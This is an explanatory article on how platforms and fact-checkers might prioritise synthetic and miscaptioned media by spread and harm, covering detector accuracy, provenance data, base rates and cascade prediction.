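# Triaging synthetic media by spread and harm instead of by authenticity

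## What it means to triage by spread and harm

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that people have made or substantially altered with AI. Social media platforms, fact-checking organisations and election authorities come across far more synthetic media, and suspicious material in general, than they can examine, so they have to triage it by deciding which items to review and act on first. A platform that triages by authenticity looks for fakes and then deals with whatever it finds. One that triages by spread and harm looks for posts that are spreading fast, reaching many people and likely to do harm, and checks whether they are fake only when the answer would change what it does.

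The shortage of reviewers is severe. Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 fact-checking organisations in 71 countries and found that 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time staff, 38.3% cut staff during 2025, and 49.6% described deepfakes and synthetic media as a major challenge. Platforms employ many more people but face many more posts. *Misinformation as a Harm* (Sehat, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites reports that Facebook had over three million flagged items a day in 2020 and that reviewers get through 25 to 100 an hour. At that rate, each day's flags would take 30,000 to 120,000 hours to review. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, wrote in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* (2026) that fact-checkers who work with Meta struggle to review deceptive posts in time. The Board was ruling on an AI-generated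 war video that drew more than 700,000 views without a review.

Attention to a post usually fades within hours. For *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets a thousand times over eleven hours, and once more after a day. The median tweet had collected half of its 24-hour views within 79.5 minutes, and about 95% of tweets gained no meaningful number of views after the first day. News videos on YouTube draw views for longer. In *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025), a quarter of the videos reached half of their first-day views within four hours, and the average time to reach half ranged from 4 to 15 hours across countries.

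Corrections tend to arrive later than that. On X, users write corrections called community notes, which appear on a post once raters with differing views find them helpful. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note and a further 7.2 hours for the raters' verdict, and 87.9% of notes never got a verdict. The 80-minute half-life is a median across tweets, most of which are obscure (in a companion sample, Pfeffer and colleagues found a median of seven views after half an hour), and a post that attracts a note has probably travelled further and lasted longer. But even if its half-life were several times the median, much of its audience would have seen it before the note appeared.

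### Fake, altered and miscaptioned

In the narrow sense, a deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, uses the word more broadly for any AI-generated or manipulated media that falsely depict events. Its definition includes an AI-generated video of a bombed city, which the narrow one excludes.

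Much misleading material involves no fakery. Miscaptioned media are authentic photographs or footage presented with a false time, place or meaning, such as an old flood posted as today's. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers about 150,000 pairs of X posts and community notes in which users called the posts misleading. Among the images, 60.2% were miscaptioned and 16.3% were AI-generated; among the videos, the shares were 75.6% and 12.8%. Most of the rest were edited by other means. These shares are approximate because the labels came from keyword matching and an AI model, which agreed with hand labels 87% to 95% of the time. They also cover only posts that received a note. Still, a perfect detector of AI-generated media would not have flagged most of these posts.

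Authenticity classification means deciding whether an item is synthetic, altered or genuine. It relies on automatic detectors, whose accuracy varies a great deal with the material, on human forensic work, and on provenance data, meaning metadata or watermarks that record how and with what tool someone made the item. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) insists on separating this question from whether the depicted event happened, which system produced the file, and whether the people shown gave permission. A valid provenance record can trace a file's history without establishing that the depicted event took place.

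A file that is harmless in one place can also do a lot of harm in another. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) traces a synthetic clip of a nuclear-like explosion to a YouTube channel that specialises in AI-generated explosions. Other users later reshared it as real footage from Iran, on TikTok and elsewhere. A detector should give the same result for the original and the reshared copies, but only the copies presented as real are likely to frighten anyone.

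### Two orders of work

A platform that puts authenticity first has its systems or staff pick out material that may be fake. A detector, provenance data or a forensic examiner supplies a verdict, and the platform labels, demotes (shows to fewer people) or removes what fails. The advantages are that the platform acts against a post only after a finding, and nobody has to guess at consequences. But the post keeps spreading during the check, reviewers spend hours on fakes hardly anyone is watching, and genuine footage with a false caption passes.

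A platform that triages by spread and harm first assesses how fast an item is moving, how many people it is reaching and how badly it could hurt them. It then moves the item up the queue or slows it for a while, and someone checks authenticity when the result would change the action. If a picture's text falsely tells voters that polling day has moved, the election office can refute it without forensic work, whether a camera or a model made the picture. The right response depends almost entirely on authenticity when a recording seems to show a candidate admitting to buying votes, because voters have a strong claim to hear it if it is genuine, and the candidate has a strong claim to see it stopped if someone fabricated it.

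Current practice already leans towards triage by spread and harm. *How Meta prioritizes content for review* (Meta, 2024) lists three factors that determine the order in which reviewers see posts: severity, virality and the likelihood that a post breaks Meta's rules. Previously, reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them mild. Evidence that a post is fake can affect the likelihood factor, so triage by spread and harm can still take authenticity into account.

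Sehat and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers, all of whom gave priority to claims that could lead to physical harm. One said audience size matters because "even a small harm can get amplified" when many people act on a claim. Some would leave a claim with little reach alone, because a fact-check would give it more visibility. Few had a systematic method, and most teams decided case by case. The interviews show that fact-checkers think in terms of spread and harm, but not that doing so produces better results than looking for fakes.

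### Speed, audience and severity

Velocity is the rate at which an item gains views or shares. Reach is the number of viewers or views it has had or is likely to have. Severity is how bad the harm is for each person affected and how hard it is to reverse.

Spread and harm can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. At 6 p.m. the day before a local election, a moderator has three posts and time for only one. A comic AI-generated video of the mayor dancing has 900,000 views and is gaining 40,000 an hour. An old photograph of a flooded school, captioned with a claim that the town's polling station will be closed tomorrow, has about 600 views, 300 of them from the last hour, and its hourly views are doubling. A fabricated nude picture of one candidate has been shared with a private group of 60 people and is not spreading further.

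Sorting by velocity or by reach puts the dancing mayor first, where moderation would prevent almost no harm. Sorting by severity puts the nude picture first, and there is a good argument for that, but strictly applied, the rule would also put every cruel post with an audience of three ahead of the photograph. The photograph doesn't rank first on any of these measures. Yet if its views keep doubling, it will gain another 9,000 by ten o'clock, in a town where that may be most of the electorate, and a missed vote can't be cast later. An authenticity check would flag the mayor and the nude picture but pass the photograph.

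Another weakness of reach is that it partly measures past exposure. A hoax that two million people saw last month may have almost no new viewers now. Moderators are concerned with preventable harm, the part of the expected harm that acting now would still avert. One fact-checker in the interviews asked for a tool that would show whether a claim was starting to spread, past its peak or no longer spreading.

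### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for triage by spread often conflate three claims: that spread and harm should decide what gets reviewed first, that they should decide what action the platform takes, and that authenticity does not matter. A person can accept any one of these without the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Spread is a fairly good guide to the order of review, mainly because a few posts get most of the views. In the X data behind *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the most-viewed tenth of 18,884 tweets drew 98.1% of all impressions. Reviewers who could find that tenth early would cover nearly everything people saw while reading one post in ten, but the 98.1% comes from impression counts that nobody has in a post's first hour.

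Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how far vaccine-related links on Facebook lowered readers' intention to get vaccinated, weighting each link's effect by its views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view. But according to CIDRAP's report on the study, unflagged sceptical links, including true but misleading stories, lowered intention by a total of 2.28 percentage points per user, against 0.05 for the flagged ones. The unflagged links had a larger effect because far more people saw them, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains. The study covered links rather than pictures or video, so it supports the general point about audience but leaves open how large the gap would be for synthetic media. Mistakes in ordering a review queue also matter little, since a harmless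 post that jumps ahead takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and its author never notices.

Letting spread decide the action is harder to defend, because the mistakes then harm the people who post. True breaking news also spreads fast. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed through internal channels. The error rate across all decisions is likely lower, since users presumably contest the decisions that look worst. But in those cases the platform had formed some view of the post, and a platform that slows a post only because it is spreading fast has formed none. The Oversight Board also holds that being misleading is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression.

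Still, a mild version of the practice exists. Outside the United States, some of Meta's systems temporarily demote a suspected post while it waits for a fact-checker, according to the Oversight Board's full decision. Jia and colleagues offer a useful principle for such cases, that the strength of the evidence should match the consequence of acting on it, so a detector score may be enough to move a post up the queue but far too weak for a public accusation. By the same principle, a velocity reading could perhaps justify a short, reversible limit on amplification, but hardly a removal.

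The remaining claim, that authenticity does not matter, has the least support. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) may come closest to supporting it. Raza found that 71.0% of 389 research papers on detecting a specific kind of deepfake dealt with video of public figures, while the observed harm came mostly from intimate imagery and voice-clone fraud. In the 2024 elections, journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users identified most of the political fakes that came to light, and detection software identified few. This is a good argument against relying on detectors, but the people who exposed those fakes still had to establish that they were fake before they could report them. Raza's evidence is also a problem for ranking by spread, since a cloned voice on a phone call can do harm while reaching only one person.

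Authenticity can help predict spread. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the top 1% of posts by engagement as among all the images in their collection, while miscaptioned images were 0.91 times as common. Calling genuine footage fake also does damage. The Oversight Board observed that people dismissed authentic material as fabricated during the 2026 crises in Iran and Venezuela.

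### What it means to limit the damage

People who say that an intervention limited the damage from a post may mean that fewer people saw it, that fewer people believed it, or that less harm followed. One of these can happen without the others. A label may reduce the number of people who believe a post without changing the number who see it. Demotion may sharply cut the number of viewers, but mostly among people who would have scrolled past or laughed. A false report that a polling station is closed does harm only when a voter stays home, but a fabricated nude picture hurts the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, so reducing belief does little for the victim.

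Exposure is the easiest of these to count, though outsiders often cannot count it directly. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) has no data on views, so it estimates them. Its model assumes that each user sees a fixed number of posts by default, plus a fixed number more for every retweet they made in the previous period, and fits both numbers to the data. Its estimates of avoided exposure therefore depend on the assumption that exposure rises linearly with sharing. Measuring belief requires surveys or experiments. Measuring harm in the world often requires knowing what particular people did and why, which is unknown for most posts.

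A reduction in spread has to be measured against what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose a post has 100,000 views when a platform demotes it, then gains 20,000 more, when it would have gained 50,000 if left alone. The demotion prevented 30,000 views, which is 60% of the views still to come and 20% of the 150,000 the post would have had in its lifetime. The longer the platform waits, the smaller the lifetime reduction, even if demotion still prevents 60% of the remaining views.

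Nobody can observe the 50,000 in this example, so researchers have to estimate it from similar posts that had no intervention, from a randomised trial or from a model. Comparing a post's views before and after the intervention overstates the intervention's effect, because views of most posts fall within hours anyway.

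## What authenticity checks can and cannot decide

Detectors look for traces that AI generators leave in the picture or sound. They can examine any file but are often wrong. Signed provenance data are much harder to fake, but most files in a feed don't have any.

### How detectors work and why they fail

Developers build a detector by training a neural network on files they know to be genuine or fake. The network scores how likely a new file is to be fake, and the detector flags files that score above a threshold the developers choose. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

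Specialised detectors look for marks that viewers can't see. For example, many image generators make a small picture and then enlarge it, which leaves regular patterns in neighbouring pixels. People can also ask a vision-language model, a general AI model that takes in both pictures and text, whether a file is real. These models seem to rely more on whether the scene makes sense. Chrysidis and colleagues describe an AI-generated image of the pope with a rainbow flag that three specialised detectors missed and three vision-language models caught. With a more plausible image of Joe Biden, the specialised detectors were right and the vision-language models were wrong.

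The invisible marks that detectors look for change when the generators change, so detectors soon become outdated. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered deepfakes from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms for *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* Detectors that were about 99% accurate on FaceForensics++, a standard test set from 2019, were 68.2% accurate on real-world deepfakes. The researchers found that 82% of existing data sets use forgery methods more than three years old. Subtitles, stickers and beauty filters in real posts also cover or alter the parts of a face that a detector examines.

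In 2020, the best entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest, caught about 82% of fakes that resembled their training data but about 65% of unfamiliar ones, according to Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) reviews research that attributes much of the apparent progress since then to shortcut learning, in which a detector picks up quirks of a data set instead of signs of forgery.

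Sharing damages the marks as well. Platforms usually recompress uploads, and a clip that passes through several of them loses more detail each time. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tested detectors on 10,000 real and fake videos put through simulated repost chains. Most of the detectors built on vision-language models defaulted to "real" and missed most of the fakes. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) paired footage of 150 real events with AI-generated versions, then re-encoded the clips, halved their resolution, lowered the frame rate and added a counterfeit news badge. Specialised detectors did poorly even on the untouched clips. Vision-language models that the researchers had trained for the task shifted towards "real" as the changes accumulated, and the badge alone was enough to cause a shift.

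A fake that has spread widely is harder to detect than a fresh one, which makes the fastest-spreading posts harder to check. A platform can partly avoid this problem by testing the first copy it received, but a clip that arrives from another app has already lost detail.

Fact-checkers have the same problem. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that passes suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, describes a recording that seemed to feature Georgia's president, in which loud music hid the telltale marks. Detectors could not determine whether a walkie-talkie recording from the war in Sudan was authentic, because radio speech has different frequencies from the speech in their training data.

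Some people also set out to fool detectors. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), cites research in which such attacks often pushed the share of deepfakes caught below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. When Microsoft trained a detector on the attackers' images, the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 41% to 2%. But an expert at the Partnership on AI's workshop guessed that someone with unlimited access to a detector would need only a day to make a generator that beats it. Developers therefore have a reason to keep good detectors away from the public, which leaves fact-checkers without them too.

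### Accuracy on real posts

Young and colleagues speculate that detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on files that come from known generators and haven't been altered to evade detection. Real posts seldom meet those conditions. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, and that open-source detectors lost about half their AUC. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses half is close to guessing.

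Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on images from X. They used 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that their labelling had marked as AI-generated and an equal number of genuine but miscaptioned images from the same years, so guessing would score 50%.

| System | Type | AI images caught | Genuine images flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Specialised detector | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
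| RINE | Specialised detector | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| BFree | Specialised detector | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Vision-language model | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Vision-language model | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Vision-language model | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

All six systems did worse on newer images. RINE caught 74.7% of the AI images from early 2023 but 39.3% of those from late 2025, and Gemma 3 fell from 82.2% to 62.2%. The systems flagged about the same share of genuine images throughout, so the decline came almost entirely from missed fakes.

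About one label in twelve in the test disagreed with a human check, so even a perfect detector would probably have scored only a little over 90%. The vision-language models also date from 2025, and today's stronger ones may do better, although the generators have improved too. But the test images are ones that users had already spotted, and fakes that nobody noticed may be harder to detect.

### Provenance data and watermarks

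The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a short record, called a manifest, of how it made the file. It adds a hash, a code that changes if the file changes, and signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. A viewer's software later checks that the signer is on a trusted list and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed since it was signed.

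Adding a provenance record, or manifest, to a file is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip it out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats a manifest as evidence when it is present and as no evidence either way when it is absent. To discourage people from removing manifests, a platform would have to treat a missing one as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this works only if genuine files also carry manifests and every site along the way preserves them.

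An intact manifest can still contain statements by the signer that are false, or true but misleading. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard promises only to reveal tampering with the manifest and with certain parts of the file. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a genuine photograph, makes a trivial change with an AI tool and lets the tool sign it. A poorly designed display would then present the photograph as AI-generated. Someone could also take a screenshot of a synthetic image and sign it as a camera original with a stolen certificate.

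A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content itself. The generator changes the pixels or sound very slightly, in a pattern that a matching decoder can still read after ordinary processing. But decoders sometimes make mistakes, skilled attackers can remove watermarks with little loss of quality, and anyone who learns the method can add the mark to a genuine picture. Malicious users of open-source generators can leave it out.

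Young and colleagues recommend using manifests and watermarks together, so that if a file loses its manifest, the watermark leads to a stored copy. They examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (codes for matching near-identical copies). Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all 20 the file's hash matched a signed manifest. An edited copy fails that test, and a recompressed one generally would too, so the method works best on files that have barely circulated.

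Records should become more common as the law begins to require them. The EU's AI Act started to require labels on deepfakes and other AI-generated content in the summer of 2026, but experts told Euronews that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement (*The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?*, 2026). People who want to deceive will still have reason to remove the marks.

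### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, 1% of them deceptive fakes, and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both fakes and genuine items. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 genuine items, which is 49,500. Of its 59,000 flags, only 16% are correct. Reviewers checking 25 to 100 items an hour would need 590 to 2,360 hours to go through all the flags.

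In general, if p is the share of uploads that are fake, t the share of fakes that the detector catches and f the share of genuine items that it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

When fakes are rare, f matters far more than t. With p at 1% and t at 95%, f would have to be below 1% for half of the flags to be correct. GPT-5-mini flagged 15.1% of genuine images in the test on X. At that rate, it would flag 5,500 fakes and about 149,000 genuine items in this example. Fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. A stricter threshold would raise that share but miss more fakes.

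The same detector is much more useful on a shorter list where fakes are more common. If 15% of 10,000 posts are fakes, close to the AI-generated share among the images in Chrysidis and colleagues' data, the 95% detector flags 1,425 fakes and 425 genuine items, and 77% of its flags are correct. This is a good reason to triage before checking authenticity, but sorting by speed alone would not produce such a list. If fakes were 1.56 times as common among the fastest posts as among all uploads, the ratio Chrysidis and colleagues found for the most viral images, their share would rise from 1% to 1.56%, and 23% of the flags would be correct. Most of the narrowing has to come from other signals, such as user reports or the judgment of someone who has read the caption.

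### What users flag on X

No one knows what share of uploads is fake. Much of the evidence about synthetic media in ordinary feeds comes from the community notes that X publishes. To build CONVEX, the collection described earlier, Chrysidis and colleagues started with 1.8 million notes that marked a post as misleading, written between January 2021 and January 2026. They kept the notes that mentioned a picture or video and whose posts were still online. Most of these posts were miscaptioned, and about one in seven was AI-generated. The number of notes on AI-generated items has grown, with jumps after the release of popular generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

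AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among the most viral videos as among all videos, and AI-generated images were even more overrepresented. People mostly responded to AI-generated posts by liking them, and were relatively more likely to reply to or reshare miscaptioned ones. AI-generated posts also took longer to receive a first note. For videos, the median time was 11.3 hours if they were AI-generated and 9.1 hours if they were miscaptioned.

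CONVEX leaves out fakes that fooled everyone, because those posts have no note. It also leaves out posts that X removed or their authors deleted, which may include some of the worst. The figures therefore cover only what users caught, and the AI-generated share of all misleading posts on X could be higher or lower.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) has the same limitation but uses stricter criteria. It covers 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 whose notes raters had found helpful, and classes 7.33% of them as AI-generated. This share is probably lower because the study includes posts with no picture or video and its data end before the 2025 surge. After adjusting for topic, account size and other differences, the study found that AI-generated posts drew 12% more views and 16% more reposts than other misleading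 posts. The AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts, so a platform that monitors only its largest accounts would miss many of them.

Drolsbach and colleagues also had an AI model rate how believable and how harmful each post was. It rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as hardly believable, compared with 62% of the others, and rated 38% of the AI-generated posts as low in harm, compared with 28% of the others. The researchers had told the model that users had flagged every post as misleading, which may have lowered the believability ratings. About 5% of posts in each group received the highest harm rating, and this result matters more for triage. Among posts that users have already flagged, knowing that one is AI-generated is almost no help in predicting whether it belongs to that 5%.

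Harmless fakes were already common in the first wave of synthetic media. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024) identified between 550 and 570 posts with synthetic images or video from December 2022 to September 2023 (the paper gives two totals), with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The numbers peaked in March 2023, after the release of the image generator Midjourney V5. Most of the posts were jokes or curiosities, and the most viewed included an invented Netflix restaurant with 69 million views. Videos were fewer but more often political, including a fabricated one of Joe Biden announcing a military draft. A system that ranked posts by views and then removed the synthetic ones would have spent much of its effort on harmless posts like the one about the restaurant.

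### What a correct answer is good for

Even a perfect authenticity check would miss a false caption and flag the Netflix restaurant. In 2020, Partnership on AI held that platforms could use detectors to choose which items people should review, but could not rely on them to decide what to do about a particular item. The accuracy figures since then give little reason to change that view.

But once a post is under review, its origin can matter a great deal. Evidence can settle whether a file is AI-generated, so a platform can label it as such without judging anyone's politics. Meta and other companies already use such labels. For a recording like the vote-buying confession described earlier, proof of fabrication may be the only defensible ground for removal.

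Raters also seem to agree more easily about origin than about context. In CONVEX, 36.2% of AI-generated videos received a verdict from raters, against 29.5% of miscaptioned ones, and the AI-generated videos needed fewer notes to receive one. For images the gap was smaller, 30.5% against 28.4%. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that this is because raters can point to visible flaws or a checking tool's output, whereas disputes about context are harder to settle. But some notes cite a chatbot's analysis as proof, and the chatbot they mention most is Grok. A version of Grok detected only 52% of AI images in the researchers' own test, so some of the agreement may come from raters trusting the same unreliable source.

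Authenticity checks matter most when someone denies genuine footage. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, someone embarrassed by a real recording can call it a deepfake and hope that enough people believe it. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. In a case anlen and Wojciak describe, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. Forensic experts concluded that it was genuine but struggled to show why, because it is harder to prove that nobody manipulated a file than to find signs of manipulation.

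Blanket denials are even harder to answer. After riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images of the violence. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that he did not say which images he meant. Some may well have been fake, but forensic examiners can't test a claim that doesn't identify a file.

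Unreliable detectors make it easier to deny that a genuine image is real. Each of the six systems that Chrysidis and colleagues tested flagged at least 15% of genuine images, and the worst flagged 31%. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of the six would flag a genuine image more than 80% of the time. Their mistakes probably overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it can't be below 31%. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can keep trying detectors until one flags it. They can also generate a close imitation, get a detector to flag it correctly, and present that result as evidence that the original is fake.

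Young and colleagues argue that the only trustworthy protection against such claims is a digital signature on the original file, ideally from the moment of capture. But signatures favour people with recent cameras and phones, and someone who films an atrocity on an old handset has no signature to offer. If audiences come to expect one, that footage will be easier to dismiss.

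## Spotting a post that is spreading fast

A platform that triages by spread has to estimate a post's eventual reach from its first minutes or hours, while its view and share counts are still small. Several signals help, but people outside the company can't see most of them.

### The signals and who can see them

The change in views per hour matters more than the total. A post with 6,000 views after two hours is growing if it drew 2,000 in the first hour and 4,000 in the second, and fading if it was the other way round. Shares per view help explain the growth. If 1,000 views produce 50 shares, people are passing the post on, but if 100,000 views produce only 50, most of the views probably come from the platform's recommendations or the author's large following.

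The follower counts of the accounts sharing a post indicate how many people could see it next. A long reshare chain, in which strangers pass on what other strangers have shared, shows that the post has spread beyond its author's own audience. Once people have copied it to other platforms, or news media or politicians have picked it up, no single company can contain it.

| Signal | Platform | Researcher | Fact-checker or election body |
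|---|---|---|---|
| Views per hour | Every post, continuously | Public counters, plus any data the platform grants | Public counters, read repeatedly |
| Shares per view | Every post | Where both counts are public | Where both counts are public |
| Followers of sharing accounts | All | Public accounts | Public accounts, one at a time |
| Depth of reshare chains | Full chain | Sometimes, by reconstruction | Rarely |
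| Copies on other platforms | Mostly its own service only | By searching | By searching, or from tips by the public |
| News or political pickup | By monitoring the news | By monitoring the news | Often early, when reporters call |

Each company sees little of an image's spread across platforms. For example, a fabricated image from August 2025 showed European leaders sitting meekly in a White House corridor, waiting for President Trump. *The Spread of Deepfakes in Digital Networks* (Tonello, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2026) traced one copy on X that drew about 105,000 views within a few hours, and another on a Bulgarian politician's Facebook page that collected hundreds of shares and thousands of comments. Readers on X had added a correction, but the Facebook copy had no label.

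Such cases have been harder for outsiders to follow since Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers track posts on Facebook. Tonello and colleagues cite reports that its replacement is less accessible and less useful. Commercial tools are expensive and usually require some technical knowledge.

### Choosing a threshold

To use these signals to trigger review, a platform has to decide what counts as fast. Suppose it flags a post whose first-hour views reach 50,000 (the absolute rule), ten times the account's usual number (the account rule), or ten times the usual number for posts on the same topic (the topic rule). In this invented example, each rule flags a different post.

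| Post | First-hour views | Usual for the account | Usual for the topic | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film star's holiday clip | 180,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 | Absolute rule |
| Student's prank video | 3,000 | 60 | 1,500 | Account rule |
| Local radio host's claim that a polling station has closed | 12,000 | 10,000 | 400 | Topic rule |

The absolute rule is simple, but it is slow to flag posts that start small. The photograph of the flooded school described earlier had 300 views in the hour before 6 p.m., and its hourly views were doubling. Even if they kept doubling, it would not pass 50,000 views an hour until the hour ending at 2 a.m. on polling day. The account rule would flag it at 6 p.m. if its author usually got 30 views an hour or fewer. That rule probably also catches more AI-generated misinformation, which tends to come from smaller accounts. But it is noisy, because it flags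 a post with 20 views if the account usually gets two, so it needs a minimum number of views as well. The topic rule suits local elections, but it requires a way to identify each post's topic, and a sudden event has no usual level to compare with.

A platform can use all the rules at once and adjust the thresholds until the number of flags matches what its reviewers can handle.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, says software reviews every video on Spotlight, its feed of public short videos, before distribution. Once a video has gained "a certain number of views", human moderators review it before it can reach a large audience. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes a more common process, in which a post goes public within seconds and moderators see it later if a classifier or a user flags it. Snap's moderators review popular videos even when nothing seems suspicious, so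 they can catch a genuine clip with a false caption as well as a fake. However, they also review many harmless videos, which have to wait for that review before reaching a large audience.

TikTok (2023) has also moved towards counting views. It said that the number of violating videos it caught had not measured its real goals, which include minimising the total views of such videos. That goal is a reason to review popular videos first, though it is less specific than Snap's rule. Meta uses virality to order its review queue, as described earlier.

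### Predicting how far a post will go

Thresholds pick out posts that are already spreading fast. A forecast would help reviewers more, and researchers have tried for more than a decade to predict the size of a cascade, the tree of reshares that grows from one post.

Almost all cascades are small, so a model meant to predict a post's final size from its first few shares would look very accurate even if it always predicted "small". Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, asked instead whether a cascade that had reached a certain size would go on to double. About half do, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

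"Can Cascades Be Predicted?" used 150,572 public photos uploaded to Facebook in June 2013, each with at least five reshares. From the first five reshares, its model predicted with 79.5% accuracy whether a photo would reach ten. The speed of those reshares was the best signal, with 78.0% accuracy on its own, whereas the content of the photo and its caption gave only 55.8%. Photos that needed fewer views for each reshare were also more likely to keep spreading. Photos whose early reshares came mostly from the original post grew more than photos passed down a chain, so a long chain is a poor early warning, even though large cascades tend to be deeper.

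Predictions became more accurate as cascades grew, so it was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would get another 25 than whether one with five would get another five. They were also more accurate for photos from pages, such as those of brands and celebrities (over 80%), than for photos from ordinary users (just under 70%). This complicates triage, because a hoax from an unknown account is harder to forecast and easier to overlook.

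The same study helps to explain why very large cascades are so hard to foresee. Cascade sizes roughly follow a power law. If α is the exponent of that law, the share of cascades of size k that go on to reach size x is

(k / x)^(α − 1).

With α close to 2, as Cheng and colleagues found, the chance that a photo with k reshares will reach x is about k/x. By this formula, half of the photos with five reshares will reach ten, and about one in a thousand will reach 5,000. The formula is only approximate. It predicts that 5% of photos with five reshares will reach 100, but the actual figures were 11% for photos posted by pages and 2% for those posted by users.

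Few posts spread widely, and this rarity causes the same problem here as it did for detectors of fakes. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 posts will reach 5,000 reshares, and that a model correctly classifies 80% of those posts and 80% of the rest. It flags 80 of the 100 and also 19,980 others, so only 0.4% of its flags are correct.

Chance also affects how far a post spreads. Cheng and colleagues discuss an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which the same content became far more popular in some separate groups of people than in others. Copies of the same Facebook photo also received very different numbers of reshares, though the model could predict fairly well which copy would do best from the early reshares of each. A prominent account may also share a post hours later, and the first five reshares would give no sign of that.

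In *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting for misinformation review. They observed retweet cascades for 30 minutes and predicted how many more retweets each would gain. They trained their model on 1,422 cascades and tested it on 352 others about different claims. The number of posts in the first half hour explained about 31% of the variation in later growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Adding how evenly those posts were spread across time and across the levels of the reshare tree raised the figure to 32%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

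The extra information seemed to help more with the 97 test cascades that already had at least 15 posts after half an hour. It raised the explained variation for these from 25% to 40%, although with so few cascades this could be chance. The average error on the logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 3.3 across all the cascades and about 1.8 for the busy ones, so a forecast of 100 more retweets for a busy cascade could easily mean 55 or 180. These forecasts are accurate enough to order a queue but not to guarantee that a post will stay small, and Gupta and colleagues warn against treating a low forecast as proof that a post is safe.

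They also tested whether early replies reveal if a rumour is true. An AI model labelled the stance, emotion and purpose of the first 15 replies to 563 rumours from six news events. On events the classifier had not seen, the best set of these labels gave an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Forecasts improve with more data, but the audience grows during the wait. Wu (2026), in *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow*, tried to predict the final shape of about 58,000 cascades, in particular how one-directional the forwarding was. With less than 30% of a cascade visible, 51% to 72% of predictions came within 20% of the right value. Accuracy passed 80% once at least half of the sharing had happened. How many more people see a post during such a wait depends on how its spread grows over time, which epidemic models are meant to describe.

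Predicting whether a post's reshares will double, as Cheng and colleagues did, may be more useful to a review team than forecasting its final size. A platform can repeat the prediction at 10, 20 and 40 reshares and move the post up the queue each time it expects the count to double.

### The Breakout Scale

A growth rate on one platform doesn't show whether a post is reaching new kinds of people. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) ranks influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public debate) by how far they have spread from one community or platform to others.

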